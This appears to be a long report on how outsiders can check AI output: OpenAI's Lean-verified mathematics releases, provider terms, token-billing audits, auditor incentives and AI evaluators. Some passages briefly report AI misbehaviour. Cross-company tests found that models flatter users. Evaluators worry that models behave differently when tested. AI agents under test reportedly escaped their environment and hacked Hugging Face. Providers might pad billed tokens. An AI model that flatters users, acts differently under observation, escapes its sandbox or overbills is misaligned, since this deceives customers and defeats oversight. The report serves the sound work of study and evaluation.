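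Errors appeared almost immediately. Mint reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error invalidated one argument and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but that is a poor estimate of the error rate because experts had hardly begun to read the papers. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the results without Lean proofs, which are more than half of the total.

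The manuscripts varied in quality. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that those he read cited other people's work better than before. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in Information Age (2026) that a senior colleague had tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and told her he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor.

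Checking the results therefore takes much longer than producing them. OpenAI said that an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive consumer service. One referee spending a working week on each of the 372 groups would need about eight years. A week is optimistic, since Lee notes that some long technical papers take years to review.

### The Yang–Mills proof

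OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company said it had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to understand the new work. It published two of the results at once, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how fast any program can solve certain logic problems. Here too the paper and the Lean code differ. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the code confirms a slightly weaker time bound than the paper gives, though still strong enough to disprove the hypothesis.

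The third result, which was secret, concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Another Millennium Prize problem asks mathematicians to put the theory on a rigorous footing by proving that it exists and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only existence. It left the 1,147-page proof with a committee of five physicists, chaired by David Gross, who would decide when to release it.

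The committee concentrated on the first of Lean's gaps. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) said on 3 November that the committee was checking whether the Lean definitions and statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Two days later, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reported that mathematicians were pressing the committee to publish. On 10 November, the committee declared itself satisfied and released about a million lines of Lean code. It withheld the written proof, which its members did "not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

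On 25 November, the committee released everything else it held and marked it as unassessed. In the accompanying statement, Douglas and colleagues disclosed that OpenAI's first formal theorem had been "a bit too weak" to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work it relies on.

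The outside check was useful. A computer had already confirmed that OpenAI's proof was valid, but it took experts to notice that the theorem was weaker than the announced result.

OpenAI described its result as part of the Yang-Mills prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, points out that the official problem statement excludes "weak existence" unless the solver also establishes properties such as the mass gap. Roughly, weak existence means showing that a series of approximations has some limit without showing enough about the limit's properties. Woit says OpenAI proved this kind of existence. But Edward Witten, who helped write the problem statement, called the proof a "very important milestone". Both could be right, since a result can be important and still fail to meet the terms of a prize. Lean cannot settle this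 disagreement, which is about what the theorem means.

The committee defended the delay by noting that the moderators of arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, also hold submissions for a few days before publishing them. A reader of Woit's blog replied in the comments on *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the comparison would hold only if the moderators published extraordinary titles and abstracts while withholding the papers. This objection is a good one because OpenAI had already announced what it had proved, so the delay kept critics from testing the claim without stopping it from spreading. OpenAI could have given the committee the same time by waiting to make its announcement. The committee now accepts that the physics community should decide such a policy openly and has promised not to delay any releases before then.

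### What OpenAI kept and what it opened

| | What OpenAI controlled | What outsiders got |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Which ones the model tried and which results to publish | The published results, without the failures |
| Model | Access, prompts and computing power | No way to repeat the discovery |
| Proofs | The papers and the first version of each formal statement | Files to check, rerun and correct |
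| Timing | When to announce each result | A chance to advise and, for Yang–Mills, control over the release of the files |

Keeping the failures private hides how often the model succeeds, which a customer would need to know before relying on it for a new problem, even though a Lean-checked theorem remains true. OpenAI has said the unsolved problems number in the thousands. If the model tried 4,000 and produced 372 groups of results, it succeeded about 9% of the time. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) made a similar point about ten results OpenAI had released in the summer. He noted that the company reported spending less than $2,000 on each success, but not how many problems it had spent that much on and found nothing.

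Those ten results also show why outsiders have to check credit separately from correctness. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that each argument came with a Lean certificate. Experts who read the papers told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it. The Navier–Stokes result led to a more serious dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. Alpöge works for a competitor, and OpenAI presumably holds the records that could settle the matter.

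In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI said on 21 September that its new model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems and that the pace had surprised its own mathematicians. Ten days earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had published a statement criticising the AI companies' "misaligned goals". OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an advisory board, but they formed an independent group, AGMAI, instead. Its nine members take no payment and will advise any AI company, but they have no power over what a company does. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, writes that apart from confidentiality requirements, members have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public.

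AGMAI is fairly independent in its own advice, judged by who pays and who decides on publication. But its job is to advise on releases, and OpenAI specified that the group would not advise on the pace of the company's mathematical work. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, AGMAI still asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models altogether. A week later, OpenAI published the 722 manuscripts and said it had drawn on the group's advice about how to release them. Another of Woit's posts, *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), records that AGMAI later called for the immediate release of the Yang–Mills details. The written proof stayed secret until 25 November.

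### Publicity or a check worth paying for

Critics see these releases as publicity that leaves mathematicians to do the checking. The Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI and mathematics that more than 150 professors backed in June, warned of this before any of the releases. It says AI developers have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do and announce results "on market timelines", according to passages quoted in Geo News' *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). It also says that plausible but unreliable proofs put reviewers under growing pressure, as The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* reports. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public, reportedly at a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion, and Lee suggests that success in mathematics could help by making its models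 seem close to general intelligence. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics called the publication of so many files at once a demonstration of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with the company.

OpenAI, by contrast, says that it wants to enable further progress in mathematics, and it has promised to fund workshops and conferences where researchers can study the results. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, the company will not seek academic credit for its models' discoveries, and the outside groups will get credit for their own explanations. OpenAI also delayed announcing its Yang–Mills result in order to check it, which suggests that publicity was not its only aim. Its model produced the written proof on 9 September, but the company waited about five weeks for the Lean version, which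 it finished on 16 October.

The Lean files are strong evidence for OpenAI's account. They let a hostile expert check the work without OpenAI's permission, and no provider's code review tool offers customers anything comparable. But they are also good publicity, because a claim that anyone can confirm is more convincing than one people must take on trust. And they may not have taken much extra work. For Navier–Stokes, formalisation added 17 hours of a model's work to the 88 it took to find the solution.

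OpenAI left others to do the work that needs people. Outsiders had to find the mismatch in the Navier–Stokes paper, strengthen the Yang–Mills theorem and trace missing credits, and they still have to make sense of hundreds of papers. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, said that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job. The evidence fits that description better than either a pure publicity stunt or a full investment in checking. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice and that subject experts guide the construction of formal libraries. So far, universities seem to have borne most of the cost of those experts' time.

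### Why most commercial work has no equivalent of Lean

Mathematics is unusually well suited to formal verification because its definitions are precise, proved theorems stay true, and Lean users can build on definitions and theorems that others have formalised. Even so, five leading physicists needed about two weeks to satisfy themselves that one formal statement meant what it should. The shop's rules for a correct invoice, by contrast, are scattered across tax law, old emails and its accountant's memory.

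Much of the shop's problem also concerns facts. Lean can establish what follows from its premises, but not whether the tax rate changed in January or where a customer lives. A market report may contain nothing to prove, since its value depends on reliable sources and a sensible forecast. Theoretical physics presents the same difficulty. In his comments on the November release, Woit wrote that a Lean proof of something new and important gives mathematicians a reason to dig through an unreadable AI paper, but that a long AI-written paper on a physical theory gives them no such reason.

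A formal proof can partly verify some software. The shop could ask for a proof that its program always applies the rate listed in an official table for the date and country of the sale. But a person would still have to check that the table was right and the rule covered exceptions, and any later edit would need a new proof.

The mismatch that Hansen's group found could also occur at the shop. Coding models usually describe their edits in plain English, and a busy manager may read the description and skip the code. Tests run only on the code, so if the description says that old invoices keep their old rate but the code changes that rate, the edit can pass every test the shop has and still not be what the manager approved.

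## How can a provider help or hinder outside checking?

Anyone can run OpenAI's Lean files through a checker without asking the company. For ordinary work, such as the online shop's tax edit, a provider can make outside checking harder through its contracts, by closing accounts, or by withholding information. The shop can still have a single edit reviewed with almost no help from the provider, but auditing a bill or measuring how often a provider's work is wrong requires things that only the provider holds.

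### Terms of use and rival models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, bar customers from using the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". The April 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbids using the service "to develop models that compete with the Services". The 2026 version keeps the ban, according to *Gemini API Terms of Service*, a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. OpenAI's consumer terms, in force since January 2026, forbid using a model's output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI".

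Providers worry about copying because a model's answers make good training material, and a competitor could use them to reproduce abilities that were expensive to develop. Anthropic argues that customers who do this use Anthropic's investment to build direct competitors.

None of these clauses forbids the shop from asking a rival's model whether the tax edit is right. The rival's model reads the edit and gives an opinion without anyone training a model. OpenAI's Codex plugin checks Claude's work this way. If anything, the terms encourage customers to check output. Anthropic requires them to accept that they should not rely on factual claims "without independently checking their accuracy". The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with businesses made the customer solely responsible for judging whether output was accurate. OpenAI replaced that version in January 2026. The August 2026 text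 quoted in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* still gives customers ownership of their output, as Anthropic's terms do.

The wording is more of a problem for companies that sell checking services. Anthropic's clause covers competing products as well as competing models, and Anthropic sells its own code reviewer, Code Review. On a literal reading, a company that built a code reviewer on Claude would need Anthropic's approval. There is no sign that Anthropic enforces the clause this way, and its terms generally allow customers to build products on Claude. But Anthropic may suspend a customer that it reasonably believes has broken the clause, without liability for resulting losses, and may end any contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. A company whose reviewer depends on Claude therefore has a motive to stay on good terms with Anthropic, even if all its revenue comes from its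 own customers.

OpenAI's 2025 agreement, by contrast, let customers use output to train models that mainly sort or classify data, as long as they did not distribute those models. The shop could have asked an OpenAI model to label thousands of old edits as right or wrong, then trained a small classifier to flag suspicious new edits. A neutral company could not have used this exception to sell the same classifier to every shop.

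OpenAI's consumer terms, including its *Europe Terms of Use*, also forbid "automatically or programmatically extracting data or Output". A person can paste a ChatGPT answer into Claude by hand, but a program that collected every answer from the site for Claude to check would break the rule. Businesses can avoid this restriction by connecting their own software to OpenAI's models through its paid interface.

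Using a rival's model as a checker may also affect a customer's protection against copyright claims. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to defend business customers against claims that a model's output infringes someone's rights. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, withdraw the promise if the customer modified the output or used it with other companies' products, and Anthropic has a similar exclusion. The shop would probably keep its protection if the rival's model only commented on the tax edit. It could lose that protection if the model rewrote the edit, though the risk is small for a tax calculation.

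### Publishing what a check finds

Some database companies forbid customers from publishing performance tests without permission. Programmers call this restriction a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a professor whose published tests had embarrassed Oracle. Neither Anthropic's Commercial Terms nor OpenAI's Service Terms contain one.

OpenAI's 2025 business agreement did include a publicity clause that could have had some of the same effect. Without written permission, neither side could make "any public statement about its relationship with the other Party". To announce that OpenAI's model got one tax edit in five wrong, the shop would have had to reveal that it was a customer. A court might well have decided that the clause concerned only marketing, but a small company may not want to risk a court case. Anthropic's publicity clause puts no such limit on customers.

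Google goes further for some unfinished products. Its *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* limit customers to testing and bar them from giving the output to a third party unless Google agrees in writing. Without that agreement, a shop trying out such a product could not show the product's output to a hired reviewer, and sending it to Claude would presumably count as disclosure too. This has little effect on everyday checking, because customers may not use these products for real work. Google also exempts many models on its cloud platform, which in April 2026 included Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rule mainly affects outsiders who want to warn buyers about a product before its full release.

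Bans on reverse engineering could cause more trouble for people who test a provider's honesty. OpenAI's 2025 agreement defined reverse engineering to include any attempt to discover the "underlying components" of its services, except where the law allows it. Chen and colleagues' test for secretly lengthened replies looks for the effects of hidden instructions, and a provider could call that an attempt to discover a component. It could say the same of a test of whether it is running the model it sold. The clause is there to prevent theft, and there is no known case of OpenAI using it against such a test, but a cautious researcher would want permission first.

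### Sending work to a second company

The providers' terms let customers decide whether a second company may see their code. Anthropic treats prompts and outputs as the customer's confidential information, which restricts what Anthropic may do with them but leaves the customer free to share them. When customers turn on an outside app in ChatGPT, they instruct OpenAI to send the app the relevant parts of their work. OpenAI takes no responsibility for what then happens to the data, but its *Plugin terms* forbid the app's developer from using the requests to develop competing models.

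The harder problem is the shop's duty to its customers. Old invoices contain names and addresses, and code sometimes contains passwords. If two AI companies hold this material, it could leak from either, and the shop needs a data agreement with each. The shop could send made-up invoices and only the three edited files, but then the reviewer could not see whether the edit breaks something elsewhere in the billing program.

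Privacy is therefore a fair reason for a provider not to send customers' work to a competitor without being asked, but a weak reason to stop customers from sending it themselves.

### Opening and closing access to competitors

In August 2025, Anthropic blocked OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of Anthropic's terms during the training of GPT models, according to the Ukrainian news site Mezha. Anthropic told Wired that OpenAI could still use its models for benchmarking and safety evaluations, so it was trying to stop a competitor from building with Claude while still letting it check Claude. Anthropic decides which purpose a use counts as, but the two are hard to separate in practice. An OpenAI engineer who compares Claude's code with GPT's learns where Claude fails and also what GPT should learn to do better.

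Later that month, the two companies published results from tests of each other's models. They had agreed to the exercise in early summer, before the block. Each company ran its own tests on the other's publicly available models, and both relaxed some safeguards to allow the tests.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, support for dangerous actions, self-preservation and the ability to get around safety checks. Mezha reports that Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models, but had concerns about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Most of the models flattered users to some degree, though o3 did not. OpenAI tested whether Claude models put higher-ranking instructions first, resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards, made things up or behaved manipulatively. The Claude models handled conflicting instructions well and often declined to answer when they might have been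 wrong. The exercise did not include GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month.

Tests of models like these could help the shop choose a reviewer, because a model that flatters people is likely to be a poor judge of their work. They also show that two competitors, when both are willing, can give each other more access than ordinary customers get, despite worries about copying and security. But companies that test each other by mutual consent may soften their criticism. Each company knew that the other was preparing to publish findings about its models. Mezha calls the exercise the first of its kind and mentions no agreement to repeat it. The companies have since replaced all the models involved.

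An acquisition can turn a provider's customer into a competitor. SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with OpenAI's, bought Cursor. On 28 August 2026, after the purchase, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. The announcement does not establish that access ended on that day.

If OpenAI carried out the plan, a programmer who wrote code with Cursor's Composer model could no longer choose a GPT model from the same menu to review it. The programmer could still install Codex separately, but the GitHub data suggest that most people use whichever reviewer comes with the product. A cut-off aimed at a competitor's sales could therefore considerably reduce how often one company's model checks another's work.

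### What an auditor must see to check a bill

A provider can also hinder checkers by withholding information. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Customers also pay for the hidden reasoning tokens. Under OpenAI's 2025 business agreement, charges were based on OpenAI's own calculation of usage. Customers had 30 days to dispute an invoice, but they would have had little evidence of an error because they couldn't see the full reasoning.

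When the reply itself is visible, an auditor can run the statistical test in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* with the prompt, the provider's report of how the model split the reply into tokens, and the probability the model gives to every possible next token. In practice, getting those probabilities requires being able to run the model.

The auditor first sends a prompt and records how many tokens the provider reports. It then makes the model write the same reply several more times, blocking any token that would change the text, so that only the split into tokens can vary. After an adjustment for how likely the model was to choose each split, this gives the average number of tokens the model would use for that text. If the average for "Damascus" is 2.1 tokens and the provider reports four, the excess is 1.9. Each reply updates a score that starts at 1:

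*new score = old score × (1 + λ × excess)*

Here λ (lambda) is a small number, chosen in advance, that sets how much each reply counts. An honest provider will sometimes report slightly more than the average and sometimes slightly less, so its score has no tendency to rise. The auditor accuses a provider only if the score passes 20, and the chance that an honest provider's score ever does is at most 5%.

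In their experiment with a small Llama model, the researchers set λ to 0.07. If a provider added three tokens to every reply, the score would rise by about 21% with each reply and pass 20 after 16 replies. With one extra token per reply, it would take 45 replies. Random variation makes detection slower, but the test detected every dishonest provider within about 70 replies. It produced no false positives in 150 audits of each of three honest providers.

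These experiments used small, openly available models to simulate providers. With a closed model, the audit can't begin until the provider gives the auditor access. But a provider could not escape detection just by behaving well during the audit, because the auditor could use replies that customers had saved earlier.

The test needs the text, so it cannot check hidden reasoning, for which the customer sees only a token count. It also misses the padding that Chen and colleagues tested for, because it checks only whether the count is right for the text.

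The paper cites Article 74(13) of the EU AI Act as a precedent for access. The passage it quotes lets market surveillance authorities see the source code of high-risk AI systems, but only when other ways of testing them have proved insufficient. These authorities are public regulators, and the passage does not give the shop's auditor a right to run a provider's model.

### What a checker must see to judge the work

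Checking the work itself takes different information from checking the bill. An auditor of the bill has to know how the model behaves, because an honest bill matches what the model did. The tax edit is correct if it applies the legal rate, however the model produced it. To check that, a reviewer needs the shop's request, the edited program, a way to run it and the official list of rates, all of which the shop can supply. The provider therefore can't prevent the check by withholding its records, though they would save time. A log might show, for example, that the model never opened the file for foreign invoices, so the reviewer would know where to look first.

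Anyone who wants to know how often a provider's work is wrong needs the provider's cooperation. A score like the one in the token audit could test a claimed error rate. Suppose the provider claims 5% and the auditor suspects 20%. The auditor checks results one at a time, multiplying the score by 4 for each wrong result (20% divided by 5%) and by 0.84 for each right one (80% divided by 95%). If the claim is true, the score does not tend to rise. If the real rate is 20%, the score will typically pass 20 after two or three dozen results.

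The auditor needs only a manageable number of results, but has to draw them at random from all the provider's work. If the provider picks them, it can leave out the failures, as OpenAI did when it published its mathematical results. A single customer can run the test on its own edits, but other buyers would not learn much about their own edits from that.

Judging each result is harder than counting tokens. If judges rejected 32% of sound work, as METR's maintainers did with human-written changes, a provider with a true error rate of 5% would appear to have a rate of about 35% and would soon fail the test. An auditor could avoid this by asking narrower questions, such as whether an invoice shows the legal tax rate. It could also mix in human work and compare the two rejection rates.

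### Access rights and their risks

The easiest remedy would be a contract clause that lets customers have any output checked by anyone, including a competitor, and publish the results. For a customer like the shop, this would mostly confirm what the terms already allow. It would help companies that build reviewers on a provider's model more, because the provider could no longer treat reviewing as forbidden competition. It could also protect people who publish unfavourable results from losing their accounts.

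Providers could reasonably object that a competitor that reviews a million of Claude's edits could also train on them and on its own verdicts. A ban on training with reviewed material, like the one in OpenAI's Plugin terms, would prohibit this, though a breach would be hard to detect. But customers already send Claude's code to OpenAI for review, so a written right to do so would add little to the risk. An audit of error rates adds even less, since it needs only dozens of results and training a competing model normally takes vastly more.

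Researchers who test whether a provider is honest need stronger protection than customers do, because their methods can look like an attack. A provider could offer them a legal safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue them or close their accounts if they act in good faith, protect other people's data and report dangerous flaws privately before publishing. But attackers would claim to be researchers, so somebody has to decide who qualifies, and a provider that decides alone can exclude its critics.

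Requests that probe a model's safeguards could teach an attacker something useful, a danger that a thousand questions about tax rates don't pose. Providers could therefore offer broad protection for tests of accuracy and billing and keep stricter conditions for tests of safeguards.

The token audit and the random sample need information that a provider can't safely hand out. A third party could instead run the check on secure computers. The provider would place the model or the sample there, and the auditor's program would examine it. Only the result would leave, so the auditor could not copy the model and no competitor would see the shop's code. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* assumes access of roughly this kind.

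A provider may still be unwilling to put its model, its most valuable asset, on another company's computers. It could run the model itself and send the auditor the probabilities, but a dishonest provider could invent probabilities that matched its bills. The auditor would need to confirm that the probabilities came from the model that served customers.

Auditing a random sample of work also requires consent, because customers who gave their code to one provider did not agree to let an auditor read it. The provider could ask them, but those who agree may be the ones whose programs are simple and contain nothing sensitive. The error rate on their work could be much lower than the rate on everyone else's.

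## Can a neutral checker stay neutral, and who should pay it?

An auditor with full access to a provider's records may still judge the provider leniently if its income depends on doing so. In many industries, the company that needs an audit picks the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. Nobody has to tell the auditor what to write, because it knows that it may lose the client if its report is strict and that a reputation for leniency attracts others.

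Suppose a reviewing firm makes $10,000 a year from checking one provider's work and expects to keep the job for five more years. An unfavourable report would cost it $50,000 in future profit. Now suppose a regulator rechecks one report in five and closes any firm it catches filing a false one. If the firm's total future profit is less than $250,000, lying is still more profitable, because a one-in-five chance of losing that much has an expected cost of less than $50,000. A firm with ten such clients has $500,000 at stake and does better to tell the truth. If the provider could neither choose the firm nor change its fee, the firm would no longer lose $50,000 by reporting honestly. These numbers are invented, but an experiment in India tested much the same remedies.

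### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to get a yearly audit from a certified firm, which the factory hires and pays. The auditor measures pollution on three visits and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for filing a false report.

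Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the auditors' reports were often false anyway. They had engineers from independent colleges repeat the auditors' measurements. For soot and dust from boilers, 7% of the auditors' readings were above the legal limit, compared with 59% of the engineers'. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, with 73% between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory was complying. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the full set of measurements at a textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some of them.

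The experiment covered 473 factories. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers drew each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
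- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the rest 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from using better firms. The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, though a few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that figure. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

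Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors still reported 39% of their soot and dust readings as just below the limit, while 14% of the engineers' readings fell in that range.

The experiment also can't show which rule was responsible for the results, because the factories got all of them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that each rule depends on the others. Without rechecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and invent the readings. Without random assignment, a lenient auditor would still attract clients. And a randomly assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements has good reason to skip them. Accuracy pay probably had its own effect, because reported pollution jumped when it began, but that comparison was not randomised. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* records that the regulator made random assignment mandatory in 2015.

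### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its bonds. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while its competitor S&P kept charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher before S&P began charging issuers. After the change, S&P's ratings rose by an average of 20% of a rating category and matched Moody's. They rose only for bonds that probably earned S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a good rating. For a typical issuer, the increase was worth about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

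A higher rating can still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same period and found that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. Perhaps companies shared more information with agencies they had hired. Evidence from recent loans points more clearly to bias. In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana (2025) studied companies whose interest payments rise when an agency downgrades them. Agencies were slower to downgrade these companies when a downgrade would raise the companies' costs, and the effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients. Legal settlements with the US government have not stopped this.

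Charging investors instead of issuers doesn't reliably fix the problem. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compares three agencies paid by issuers with Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2022) argues that regulation can inflate ratings even when investors pay. For example, a fund allowed to hold only highly rated bonds might prefer a lenient agency.

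The online shop could be in the same position. If its business customers demanded proof that somebody had reviewed its billing program, the shop might want the cheapest certificate. Having the buyer pay works best when the buyer loses money from errors the checker misses.

### Which lessons apply to AI

Rechecks worked in Gujarat because a second engineer could measure the same chimney. Some AI output can be rechecked the same way. Two accountants can separately compare an invoice with the official tax rate, and if they disagree, one of them is wrong. Judgements about an AI company are harder to recheck, because no legal limit defines when its safeguards are good enough. A second auditor who disagreed with the first might have a different opinion rather than have found a mistake.

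Random assignment requires enough qualified auditors. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, and more wanted to join than it needed. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, there are a few dozen AI evaluation organisations in the world, and people with the right expertise have often worked with the people they would be assessing. An AI provider also has more secrets to lose than a textile factory, so it could reasonably refuse an auditor with poor security or ties to a competitor. A public body could deal with this by approving a list of auditors and then choosing from it at random.

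Checking AI output should be easier than checking factories in one respect. Gujarat's auditors announced their visits, so a factory could run its filters during the visit and switch them off afterwards. Tests of AI models have a similar weakness, since evaluators told NPR they worried that models recognise tests and behave differently during them. An auditor can avoid this by using work that customers have already received, as in the token audit.

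But an honest report also needs consequences. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories in the study. No one has that power over a coding model with a high error rate. Customers could leave if someone published the rate and they could compare it with other providers' rates.

### Paying auditors for what they catch

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) warn in *Both eyes open* that paying auditors only when they find something wrong could destroy a market for auditing AI companies. In their model, the law requires every AI company to use a private regulator, which the published version (Bova et al., 2024) calls an auditor. Each auditor decides whether to invest in good detection tools, and the company sees that choice before deciding whether to develop its system safely.

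In their main example, a careful auditor loses 1 unit of money from its investment, and a careless one breaks even. The careful auditor catches 60% of unsafe companies and the careless one catches none. The government has 1.2 units to offer per company. Consider a company that behaves safely only when it sees a careful auditor:

| | Careful auditor earns | Careless auditor earns |
|---|---|---|
| Government pays a bounty for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
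| Government pays everyone, but takes the money back after a missed failure | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a careful auditor deters the company from unsafe behaviour, so the auditor has nothing to catch and doesn't recover what it spent on careful work. Auditors learn to be careless, and companies go back to being unsafe. Under the second scheme, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, the careful auditor is paid for the safe behaviour it causes. As long as careless auditors catch nothing, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of careful work. It has to be higher if they catch some failures by luck.

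In the model, the vigilant scheme can also fail in several ways. The most important is that the government may not find out about failures the auditor missed, and it has no other way to tell good auditors from bad. If companies behave unsafely whatever the auditor does, even a careful auditor will often miss something and lose its payment, so it may give up. Much higher payments would solve that problem but encourage strict auditing where the risks are too small to justify the delay. Even under good conditions, some auditors in the model become complacent once companies behave well, and unsafe behaviour returns.

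Bova and colleagues also assume 50 AI companies and 50 auditors that learn by copying whoever does best. When they cut the number of companies to about ten, the scheme worked less well, which is a concern because only a handful of companies develop the leading AI models.

Errors in ordinary output, such as the shop's invoices, may go unnoticed, and then nobody can take back the auditor's money. Gujarat's second-year scheme suggests a way around this. The engineers' repeat readings showed which auditors had been inaccurate, so the researchers could reduce those auditors' pay without waiting for a disaster to reveal the mistake.

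### Who evaluates AI companies today

The existing AI evaluators are small, and their funding varies. METR, which ran the experiment with software maintainers described earlier, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. CNBC (2026) reports that METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it accepts free use of the companies' models. It has disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Some AI company staff work in the same building as METR, and some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

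METR's disclosures suggest that refusing fees is only part of being independent. If METR lost access to an AI company's unreleased models, it would still have its funding but could no longer do some of its most important work. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consults also takes no payment, but it can give advice without such access.

Vals AI is a business that builds tests of how well models do industry-specific tasks. It has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year and raised $40 million in August. Transluce, a nonprofit, and Apollo Research both study how models behave, including whether they deceive people.

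AI companies can also pressure evaluators by limiting their testing time. According to NPR, the nonprofit SecureBio agreed with OpenAI to spend five business days testing the biological knowledge of GPT-6 Astra before its release, but received only four and had to reduce the scope of its test. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation is often expected to need at least 20. SecureBio disclosed the lost time itself because evaluators who follow the standard are expected to report their working conditions. Disclosure doesn't give evaluators more time, but it helps readers judge how much to trust the result.

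### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI let METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, examine its internal records, and METR took no payment for the work. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak had been METR's main technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

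OpenAI said all three researchers had mishandled sensitive information and that it had found a pattern of violations. The Journal's sources, whom the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than this and that it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns.

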